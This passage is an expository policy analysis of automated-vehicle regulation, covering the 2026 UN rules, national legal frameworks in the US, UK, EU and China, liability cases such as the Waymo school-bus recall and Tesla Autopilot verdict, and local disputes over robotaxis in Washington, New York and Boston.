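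Both methods suit features that engineers can measure, such as stopping distance. Driving skill is much harder to test, because a system that mishandles one traffic situation in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of completing 500 randomly chosen tests without an error. Regulators have therefore turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

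Part of an invented safety case might deal with school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off:

1. The maker claims that its car will stop for the bus and stay stopped.
2. It argues that this follows if the car recognises the bus and its flashing lights early enough, applies the local rule, and does not move off until the lights go out.
3. It supports each part with simulations, track tests and records of real encounters.
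4. It lists its assumptions, for example that dirt does not hide the lights, and says what would prove the claim wrong.

A reviewer can challenge any of these steps. But a well-organised case may still omit a hazard that nobody thought of, so the method's value depends on how skilled and independent the reviewer is.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body for international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They have the same technical basis but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China.

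Both apply from Level 3 upwards. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they do not cover assisted driving. Level 2 systems come under UNECE's separate *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which leaves the driver responsible.

The new rules place five main duties on a maker.

The first is to run a safety management system, the procedures a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check its own work. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that auditors must examine this system and that it must cover the product's whole life.

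The maker also has to submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence does not convince them.

Evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Simulations must also meet credibility criteria, because one in which pedestrians never hesitate could overstate a car's safety.

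After the vehicle goes on sale, the maker has to monitor it and report safety problems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as a feedback loop for regulators, with separate categories for "critical" and "significant" occurrences.

Each vehicle needs a data recorder. Under draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs, investigators should be able to retrieve the data through a publicly standardised interface, and the car's display should show when someone switched the automation on or off. This record matters most when a driver and a manufacturer each say the other was in control at the time of a crash.

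The rules also distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a system that needs one must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

### As safe as which driver?

Under both texts, an automated driving system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. If careful drivers have a crash risk of 1 per mile, and impaired or distracted drivers, who drive 10% of all miles, have a risk of 5, the average risk is 1.4. A system 20% safer than that average would have a risk of 1.12, which is still higher than a careful driver's.

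The rules give no figure for the careful driver's crash rate. The draft guidance treats the benchmark as a general concept and lets each maker explain how it has applied it. A maker may model a reference driver, compare the system's behaviour with good driving practice or combine methods, and the guidance treats none of these methods as better by default. Two companies could therefore pass by quite different standards.

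Before the vote, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that the benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria". It also criticised a draft clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because even a car that works properly may be unable to avoid some crashes. The Alliance preferred scenario-based measures with clear limits, though it supported adoption of the GTR.

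The objection to the missing figure is sound, but makers would tune their software to a fixed set of published scenarios and could still miss rare situations. The UN negotiators deliberately chose a different approach. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. This gives approval authorities a lot of discretion, so they will need staff who can find the flaws in a safety case written by a company's best engineers.

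Papers from an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), show that several practical details are still unsettled. In one proposal, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council point out that the text does not clearly define when a handover to the user begins. Britain found some requirements with no method of assessing them. It also suggested possible new rules on how a car should perform when remote support does not answer, the main problem during San Francisco's power cut. Japan wants to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving and investigators may struggle to find out why it made a mistake.

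Seven parties, including the European Union, the United States and China, asked in November 2026 for authority to prepare amendments. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author developed with AI tools and describes as not authoritative, gives January 2029 as the target for the final drafts.

### Who is bound from January 2027

The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the new Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation will enter into force for them six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. It will not bind a member that objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation on that date. UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

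For the others, the main consequence is mutual recognition. If the Dutch authority approves a system, Japan should accept that approval without repeating the tests. Recognition covers the vehicle as a product. It does not require Japan to let the vehicle carry passengers in Tokyo, and it does not determine who pays after a crash there.

The GTR is not directly binding. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start the process of bringing all or part of the GTR into national law. A country that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing. The United States could therefore vote for the GTR and still have no binding federal rule based on it years later.

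### Four legal systems in late 2026

| Place | Selling the vehicle | Operating it | Who answers for the driving | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Self-certification, or an exemption | State permits or other state rules | Varies by state | State liability law and insurance |
| United Kingdom | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving | Licensed operator if nobody on board is in charge | The company behind the authorised system | Insurer pays first, then may recover the money |
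| European Union | Type approval | National and local rules | National law | National law, with EU rules on defective products |
| China | Official approval, with a mandatory standard from July 2027 | National approvals and local trials | Maker or importer, under a draft law | Compulsory insurance, then fault and product liability |

Federal law in the United States strictly regulates some parts of an automated vehicle but barely regulates how it drives. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis. A driverless taxi built from an ordinary car can meet every federal standard because it still has a steering wheel, mirrors and pedals, while a vehicle without them may need an exemption even if its software drives better.

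Zoox, which is owned by Amazon, self-certified a taxi with facing seats and no manual controls, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the company was entitled to do so. In August 2025, the agency closed the inquiry and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration use. Commercial service requires a broader exemption, which can cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. One route to it requires the maker to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies with federal safety standards. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals, came under investigation in 2026. Under self-certification, regulators can begin investigating after a maker has already committed to a design.

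NHTSA has been working on the mismatch. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 federal standards apply to unconventional vehicles, especially automated ones. In July 2026, the agency began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The comment period runs until July 2027.

The Alliance argues that a compulsory safety case would not fit American law. Federal standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to determine for themselves whether they comply, and a safety case depends on the reviewer's judgement. But the present system has no objective measure of driving skill either, and leaves the subject to the states and to recalls. As a way forward, the Alliance suggests putting documentation and reporting duties in ordinary regulations instead of the vehicle standards.

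California fills part of the gap with its DMV permits, and companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The state has also partly settled who is responsible for bad driving. Police officers used to have no obvious person to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, but since July 2026 an officer who sees a violation has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

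Britain has the most complete rules on paper. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" covering safety and obedience to traffic law, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. In a private car with the system on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives but must still take over when properly asked and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Where a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

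Most of this was not yet in operation in 2026. *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that the government still had to write secondary legislation and guidance, and ministers were aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, companies could apply to run pilot passenger services.

The European Union has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which already requires safety management and reports on vehicles in use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN regulation into this framework. National governments still decide where the vehicles may run. Germany, for example, has allowed Level 4 vehicles since 2021, but only in approved operating areas and with a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off remotely.

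### China's standard and draft road law

China is adding binding rules faster than the other three. Its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, came out on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety file, and confirmatory tests by a third party. The standard follows the GTR but adds test scenarios for Chinese traffic.

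China's rules are also more specific about stopping. If a Level 3 user does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim for the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that makers must also monitor whether a Level 3 driver is ready to take over and explain the system's limits in the manual, online and on the car's displays. A separate standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

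The national legislature began considering a revised road traffic law in August 2026. According to *Draft Revision*, an unofficial translation, each automated vehicle would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before entering the market. While the automation is on, the maker or importer would have to deal with any violation, and a company that blamed something else would have to prove it. Makers would also have to prevent anyone from switching the system on outside the conditions it was designed for.

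The Alliance told NHTSA that a duty to obey traffic law cannot work as an objective federal standard in the United States, because the rules differ between states and often call for judgement. China avoids the first problem because it has one national road law, and in September officials there published a draft method for testing compliance with traffic rules, for comment. Chinese rules still call for judgement, since a car that never crosses a solid line will stay stuck behind a broken-down lorry.

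Local rules can be stricter than national ones. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require one remote safety officer for each driverless vehicle in a trial, or one for every three with special approval. Waymo's ratio is about one to 43, for staff who only give advice, but the difference would still matter to a company planning to save labour costs. Shanghai operators must also send someone to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes.

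### Correcting a fault after deployment

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars.

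A software recall is mainly a legal record. The company reports the defect and its correction to the regulator and installs the correction remotely, so no car has to visit a garage. Every car in a fleet can receive the correction within days, which is a large advantage over retraining human drivers. However, because the cars run the same software, the original defect also spread through the fleet.

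Austin reported further violations after the recall, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own investigation in January 2026. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined and the district could not compel it to stop.

Judging the size of the problem from 19 violations requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The count also shows little about whether a correction has worked. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass illegally less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. A regulator could ask for that many before closing an investigation.

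Much of the evidence in Austin came from cameras on the school buses, not from the company. The UN rules are meant to make manufacturers find and report such problems themselves, but reports based on harm would not be enough. The Alliance says the draft GTR includes thresholds based on medical attention or a vehicle needing a tow, and complains that buying a bandage at a pharmacy could count. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone would meet neither threshold.

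Regulators therefore also want leading indicators, measurements that warn of danger before a crash. The European Commission tested some on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure would not have helped in Austin, where a car could keep a safe distance from everything around it and still break the law, so regulators also need a count of traffic violations.

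### Who pays when control is shared

Responsibility is fairly simple to assign when nobody in the vehicle is driving. The injured person claims against the operator or its insurer, and the companies can then dispute whose component failed. Responsibility is harder to assign under partial automation because the driver and the system both contribute to what the car does.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided such a case against Tesla. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

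Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. They also relied on crash data that their expert had recovered from the car's computer and that Tesla had said it did not have. A mandatory recorder with a standard interface would make disputes over crash data less likely.

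The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Compensation came to about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a company for its conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and another jury might weigh the same facts differently. But the verdict shows that a carmaker can be held liable even if the manual tells the driver to pay attention. It also gives carmakers a financial reason to prevent foreseeable misuse, even where no vehicle standard requires them to.

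*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that September 2026 guidance from China's highest court covers crashes involving both driver fault and a vehicle defect, and provides remedies for misleading claims about a system's abilities. Courts may also order companies to hand over complete driving records. The draft road law treats traffic violations separately from compensation, so a manufacturer could be held responsible when its vehicle runs a red light, while the ordinary rules on insurance and fault determine who pays the victim.

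Courts can take years to divide the blame, as happened in Florida. Britain makes the insurer pay the victim first when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims get paid sooner, but the approach works only if insurers can afford to pursue manufacturers and can get the data they need. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

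### Meaningful human control

Liability law can always assign the cost to someone, but that person may not deserve the blame. Philosophers and engineers have approached the question of blame through the idea of meaningful human control, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology proposed two conditions for such control.

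The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. An automated taxi meets this condition when it stops for a school bus because the lights are flashing and would not have stopped if the bus were parked and empty. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and be able to recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

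Holding the steering wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. The driver may be legally responsible, but tracing fails if the driver could not realistically have understood their role, as may have happened on Volvo's test track. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

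A driverless taxi can meet the tracing condition with nobody on board if identifiable people at the company understand the system's limits and have the authority to stop the service. A safety management system should establish roughly this. Britain's user-in-charge rule has a similar basis, since it removes blame from people for driving that they are not supposed to supervise under the law.

The main objection is that the conditions are too vague for a court. Tracking does not specify whose reasons should count when a passenger is in a hurry and a pedestrian wants to cross, and tracing does not set how much understanding is enough. The conditions are more useful to someone designing a system or a law. A legislator can ask what each person who might be blamed knew, and whether they had the time and means to prevent the harm.

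### Does slow regulation delay adoption?

Companies and commentators often argue that the law lags behind the technology and holds it back. Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) says large-scale commercial deployment requires a national legal framework. MLex's *China proposes road-safety framework for autonomous vehicles in law revamp* (2026) says the draft law will probably help remove legal barriers. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir says fragmented rules have caused confusion and extra work for developers.

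Lawmaking has been slow, but it is unclear whether this explains why adoption took longer than people expected. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and a company with finished software still could not use the full scheme in 2026. Yet driverless taxis grew fastest in the United States, which had no federal rule on how they should drive. China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that China had opened more than 57,000 kilometres of road for testing and demonstration before the legislature saw the draft law, and that vehicles had covered over 220 million kilometres in tests. Local permits had been enough to allow this activity.

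Level 3 private cars are a better test because the law came before the cars. Germany changed its road traffic law to allow them in 2017, and a UN regulation for automated lane keeping has been in force since 2021. The cars remain very rare. High prices and narrow operating conditions probably held them back more than missing rules did, although the UN regulation's initial speed limit of 60 km/h also made the systems less attractive.

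The best defence of the delay argument is that companies choose where to start. If they start in places with permissive rules, their growth there shows little about places that forbid driverless service. A company cannot launch a driverless service in a city where the law requires a human driver, however good its software is. The term "regulatory lag" often covers both a lack of detailed safety rules, which has not stopped adoption, and a lack of legal permission, which can stop it completely.

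A researcher could measure how long the law delays driverless services by comparing cities of similar size, climate and income in states that legalised them in different years. If services opened soon after each change in the law, the law was probably the obstacle. If they opened years later, or in the order in which companies had planned to map the cities, the delay probably had another cause.

### Does regulation create trust?

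The UN rules are meant to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public. They could plausibly do so, since passengers have to rely on other people's evidence about safety, and one of Deng and He's interviewees found market approval reassuring.

In the Wuhan survey, however, 66% of respondents called robotaxis safe and 77% thought oversight insufficient, so at least 43% held both views. Their confidence in the cars did not depend on confidence in the rules. They may have relied on their own rides or on what friends told them. Better rules might still have increased their trust, but a single survey cannot show this.

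Regulation can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Approval applies to a particular system in its operational design domain, and under the UN rules it rests partly on the maker's own argument. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology". A buyer who hears only that the UN has approved self-driving cars could easily miss these limits.

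The danger is greatest at Level 2, where an authority can approve a driver-assistance system because a human will supervise it, but a driver may take the approval as a reason to supervise less.

An experiment could separate useful trust from overtrust. Researchers would randomly assign drivers to three groups. They would tell the first group that an authority had approved their Level 2 system, tell the second the same news and add that the approval assumes a driver who is always ready to act, and tell the third nothing about approval. They would then measure how closely each group watched the road in a simulator. If the short announcement reduced attention and the longer one did not, authorities would have a reason to include the added sentence when they announce approvals.

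## Consent of people and cities that did not choose the technology

Official approval may reassure buyers and passengers, but many of the people near an automated vehicle are neither. Public consent is acceptance by the people and cities exposed to automated vehicles, whether or not they use them. A passenger who distrusts a driverless taxi can take a bus, but a pedestrian has to share the junction with it, and firefighters may have to work around one stopped in front of a hydrant.

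### Trusting the car and objecting to the service

A person can trust self-driving cars and still object to them. Sam Schwartz, a former traffic commissioner of New York City and a leading sceptic of the technology, said he "felt completely safe" on about a dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). But he doubts that the cars will keep to the speed limit once ten companies are competing, and he fears a repeat of Uber's arrival, which filled New York's streets with cars and devastated the yellow-cab trade.

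A city can also be divided over driverless cars. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies and fire chief objected. Fire crews had recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars got in their way. Passengers adopted the service anyway, and driverless mileage in the state grew quickly.

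Pedestrians are not asked to consent to human drivers, but elected legislatures decided who may drive and on what terms, and voters can press them to change those terms. Requiring every individual's consent to automated vehicles would be impossible, because one refusal could stop any vehicle. Public consent therefore has to be collective, but it is not always clear who can give it, since a city's elected officials may disagree. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposal in Minneapolis to put a paid human "safety monitor" in every self-driving car. FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports that the city council passed an ordinance requiring a person on board, the mayor vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto in October.

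### Who objects, and what would satisfy them

Emergency services complain mainly about obstruction, as San Francisco's did after the December 2025 power cut. An operator could address this complaint by clearing its cars faster, even if its crash rate stayed the same.

City governments object that they have to live with decisions made elsewhere. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transport authority, can only press state and federal regulators for more data and for permits that depend on performance. WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026) reports that about 100 people rallied before a council hearing in May 2026, and that officials said they were alarmed that the city had so little power over driverless cars. One argument for state control is that a taxi that crosses several municipalities in one trip can't easily follow different rules in each.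 That argument is weaker for local matters such as where cars may wait or how quickly someone must move them.

Drivers' unions object to automated vehicles on grounds of both safety and jobs. Tom Mari (2025), the president of a Boston branch of the Teamsters, called driverless vehicles a serious threat to public safety and to the livelihoods of professional drivers. Petersen (2026) reports in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* that drivers' unions rallied in neighbouring Cambridge and that groups warned a city committee about both risks. Bhairavi Desai of New York's Taxi Workers Alliance told Nessen that Uber's business model had threatened drivers' working conditions, while automation threatens "the idea of this job at all". Crash data can address the safety objection but not the one about jobs, because even a safe automated taxi replaces a driver. Cities do not normally let workers block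 a competitor, but they can require the competitor to help pay for the transition.

Disability groups are enthusiastic about automated vehicles but set conditions. The American Foundation for the Blind's *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of people who were blind or had low vision thought developing automated vehicles was important, compared with 41% of sighted people. One reason is that some human drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs. Yet only 49% of blind people who had used an automated vehicle found it fully accessible. Some had trouble finding the car, and one had often been dropped off far from the destination. Few people with mobility disabilities had used one, probably because most of the vehicles can't take a wheelchair. The foundation wants cities to require access before companies have thousands of cars on the road.

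Groups that represent cyclists, pedestrians and public transport users are divided. In Washington, the cycling association WABA (2026) praised a bill to allow automated vehicles for its caution, and the Coalition for Smarter Growth also backed it in *Support for the B26-0684* (2026). A representative of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called for stronger protections for transit and privacy and against congestion (James, 2026, *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections*). In New York State, some safety advocates joined unions in opposing driverless taxis.

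### Washington, D.C.

The dispute in Washington began when the District's transport department failed to deliver a report on time. A 2020 law gave the department until October 2022 to recommend how to admit automated vehicles, and it missed the deadline by years, according to *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* by Masley, who supports automated vehicles. The department also drafted rules for a testing programme in January 2022 but never finished them. In April 2026 it published a study of other cities, but researchers had done much of the work in 2024, before Waymo's main expansion, as Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer* (2026) noted.

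Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, refused to hold a hearing on an earlier bill until the main report arrived. He said that residents should not be "treated like test subjects" and that he did not mind other cities going first. Masley blames Allen as well as the department and the mayor, because no law required the council to wait.

On May 1, 2026, Allen introduced his own bill. Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026) reports that he wanted to prevent a repeat of San Francisco's blackout. The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) was an attempt to address the concerns of nearly every group that had objected.

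| Concern | What the bill proposed |
|---|---|
| Crashes | At least 180 days and 250,000 miles of local testing, and refusal of a permit if the cars would be riskier than a human driver "of average competence" |
| Emergency scenes | A plan for working with police and fire crews, including at motorcades and demonstrations |
| Power or network failure | A plan for keeping the service running and limiting its effect on traffic |
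| Congestion | A tax of 15 cents a mile and a limit of 200 cars per operator until 2028 |
| Drivers' jobs | A study of the effects, and part of the revenue for retraining |
| Unequal access | Before a fleet could grow, a plan to serve all eight wards and let disabled people request rides |

The committee heard witnesses all day on July 13. Fischer and Reinstein (2026), in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, report that companies and business groups mostly supported the bill but disliked its cost and limits, including a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit fee and a ban on paid rides until 2028. Unions and drivers opposed it, citing the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. The local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, Metro DC DSA (2026), had already objected that any safety benefits would belong to the software's owners, not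 the public.

Supporters replied with safety data and criticised the limits. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Testimony* that a limit of 200 cars per operator would leave people waiting more than 30 minutes on average, and recommended a limit of at least 600. It called the mileage tax unfair because petrol tax costs a human driver only about 1.4 cents a mile. It preferred giving displaced drivers cash to retraining them, since most drive part-time and have little else in common.

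On October 15, Janeese Lewis George, a council member and the presumptive next mayor, wrote that the District faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" (quoted by the local blogger Prince Of Petworth, 2026, in *JLG*). Allen's own committee voted the bill down on November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

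Waymo had been testing in the District with safety drivers since April 2024, so the immediate obstacle to a driverless service was legal and political. Lewis George's statement was about workers, which suggests that an even better crash record might not have won the next mayor's support. The defeat does not show that most residents opposed the service, because there was no referendum and the people who testify at a weekday hearing are seldom typical of a city.

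### New York and Boston

In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting towns and cities outside New York City opt into driverless pilots, which companies would have paid $1 million to join. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that she withdrew the plan in February after unions, safety advocates and a drivers' guild that Uber supports opposed it. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities and none in New York. Waymo's permit to test there with human drivers had expired by September.

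Popa mainly credits the taxi lobby. Waymo has also campaigned, spending about $1.1 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and funding a new group, A Better Road Forward, which describes itself as a coalition of New Yorkers. The company says many residents want the service but have no platform. That may be true, but support from a group that depends on Waymo's money is weak evidence of what residents want, as is opposition from a group that depends on Uber's.

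Corrected safety data did not settle the dispute. In July, Schwartz's research team reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, then retracted the study after Waymo found serious errors. In the corrected version, Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes. A Waymo safety director called the episode counterproductive. Schwartz accepted that Waymo's safety record was better than his team had first reported, but he still saw problems.

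Tesla tested its Cybercab in Manhattan and Brooklyn without telling the city's transport department. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, explains that these cars needed no permit because they had steering wheels and a person supervising. Pedestrians had as little say in encountering a Cybercab as a Waymo car, but only Waymo had to go through a long approval process. Research on supervision gives good reason to question the permit rule's assumption that a supervising driver protects the public.

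Boston's councillors considered making a human supervisor compulsory in self-driving cars. At a four-hour hearing in July 2025 they were sceptical or openly opposed, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). By October they had a draft ordinance that would bar self-driving cars until the city had studied the effect on drivers' jobs and set up permits, and would then require a human safety operator in every car, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson called this a ban "based entirely on vibes", as The Daily Upside's *Boston Wages War on Waymo* reports, and councillors postponed their vote. The remark is unfair to the proposed study, which would have gathered evidence, but it has more merit as a criticism of the permanent operator requirement, which would have applied whatever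 the study found.

### How safe the public wants the cars to be

The bill in Washington required only that automated vehicles be no riskier than an average driver, but surveys suggest that many people want them to be much safer. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. The researchers modelled how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk grew, then compared the risk levels that the same share accepted for each kind of car.

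Respondents considered self-driving cars tolerable only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for the level that the researchers called broadly acceptable, a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes puts its rate at about one-fifth or one-sixth of the human rate, which would meet the tolerable standard if injuries are a fair guide. Proving the same for deaths would take far longer. At the American death rate of 2022, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is four times as safe requires about 900 million miles without a death, and showing that it is 100 times as safe requires about 22 billion. A government that adopted the stricter standard and insisted on proof from road deaths would in practice ban the vehicles for a long time.

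In three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021) investigated why people want automated cars to be safer than human drivers rather than just as safe. They identified two causes. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs better than a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes their own crash risk is half the average will see a car that is 40% safer than average as less safe than driving themselves. They found both biases hard to overcome, and suggested that companies may be wrong to make safety their main selling point.

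Research linking people's safety demands to their opinions of their own driving explains the demands of potential users better than those of bystanders. A pedestrian's opinion of their own driving is irrelevant to whether someone else's car should be automated. Bystanders might accept a lower safety standard for that reason, or demand a higher one because they bear the risk without getting a ride. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times as large as involuntary ones, although later researchers disputed the figure. A survey could test whether bystanders demand a higher or lower standard than users by describing the same car and risk to everyone, then asking a random half of respondents to judge it as passengers and the rest as pedestrians.

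### The argument that delay costs lives

People may die in ordinary crashes while the public waits for automated vehicles to become nearly perfect. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) made this case in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report that modelled American road deaths over several decades under different policies. One policy allowed automated vehicles on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all the modelled scenarios, and in many of them the difference eventually exceeded half a million lives.

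1. Human driving kills a great many people, about 40,000 a year in the United States.
2. A vehicle only slightly safer than the average driver prevents some of these deaths when it takes over their miles.
3. Early deployment helps the vehicles improve, or at least does not slow them down.
4. Early failures do not provoke a reaction that keeps safer vehicles off the road later.
5. So waiting for nearly perfect vehicles costs lives.

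In a hypothetical example, automated vehicles drive 10% of American miles for ten years while improving steadily from 10% to 90% safer than human drivers. They are 50% safer on average and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year, or 20,000 over the decade. Waiting until the vehicles are 90% safer would prevent none of those deaths.

Advocates have applied the argument to Washington. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website critical of the delay, lists 129 road deaths between January 2023 and December 2025 under the words "since delay began". Driverless taxis would have prevented few of these deaths. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that 2,400 driverless taxis would make up less than 0.5% of cars in the District at midday. If they drove 0.5% of the miles and never had a fatal crash, they would have prevented less than one death in those three years. Taxis spend more of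 the day on the road than private cars do, so their share of miles could be higher, but a 2% share would have prevented only about three deaths.

The think tank argues that the taxis would not worsen congestion because their share is small, but the small share also limits how many lives they could save. The argument against delay is stronger if delay today also postpones the time when automated vehicles drive a third of all miles, since that could eventually lead to many preventable deaths.

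The choice that Kalra and Groves modelled has also changed. Waymo already meets the 75% standard for injury crashes, though it has not yet been shown to meet it for deaths. A city considering Waymo is therefore no longer deciding whether to accept a car that is barely better than a human driver, but it may well face that choice with newer companies, whose safety records are shorter or private.

### Who bears the risk, and what a failure costs

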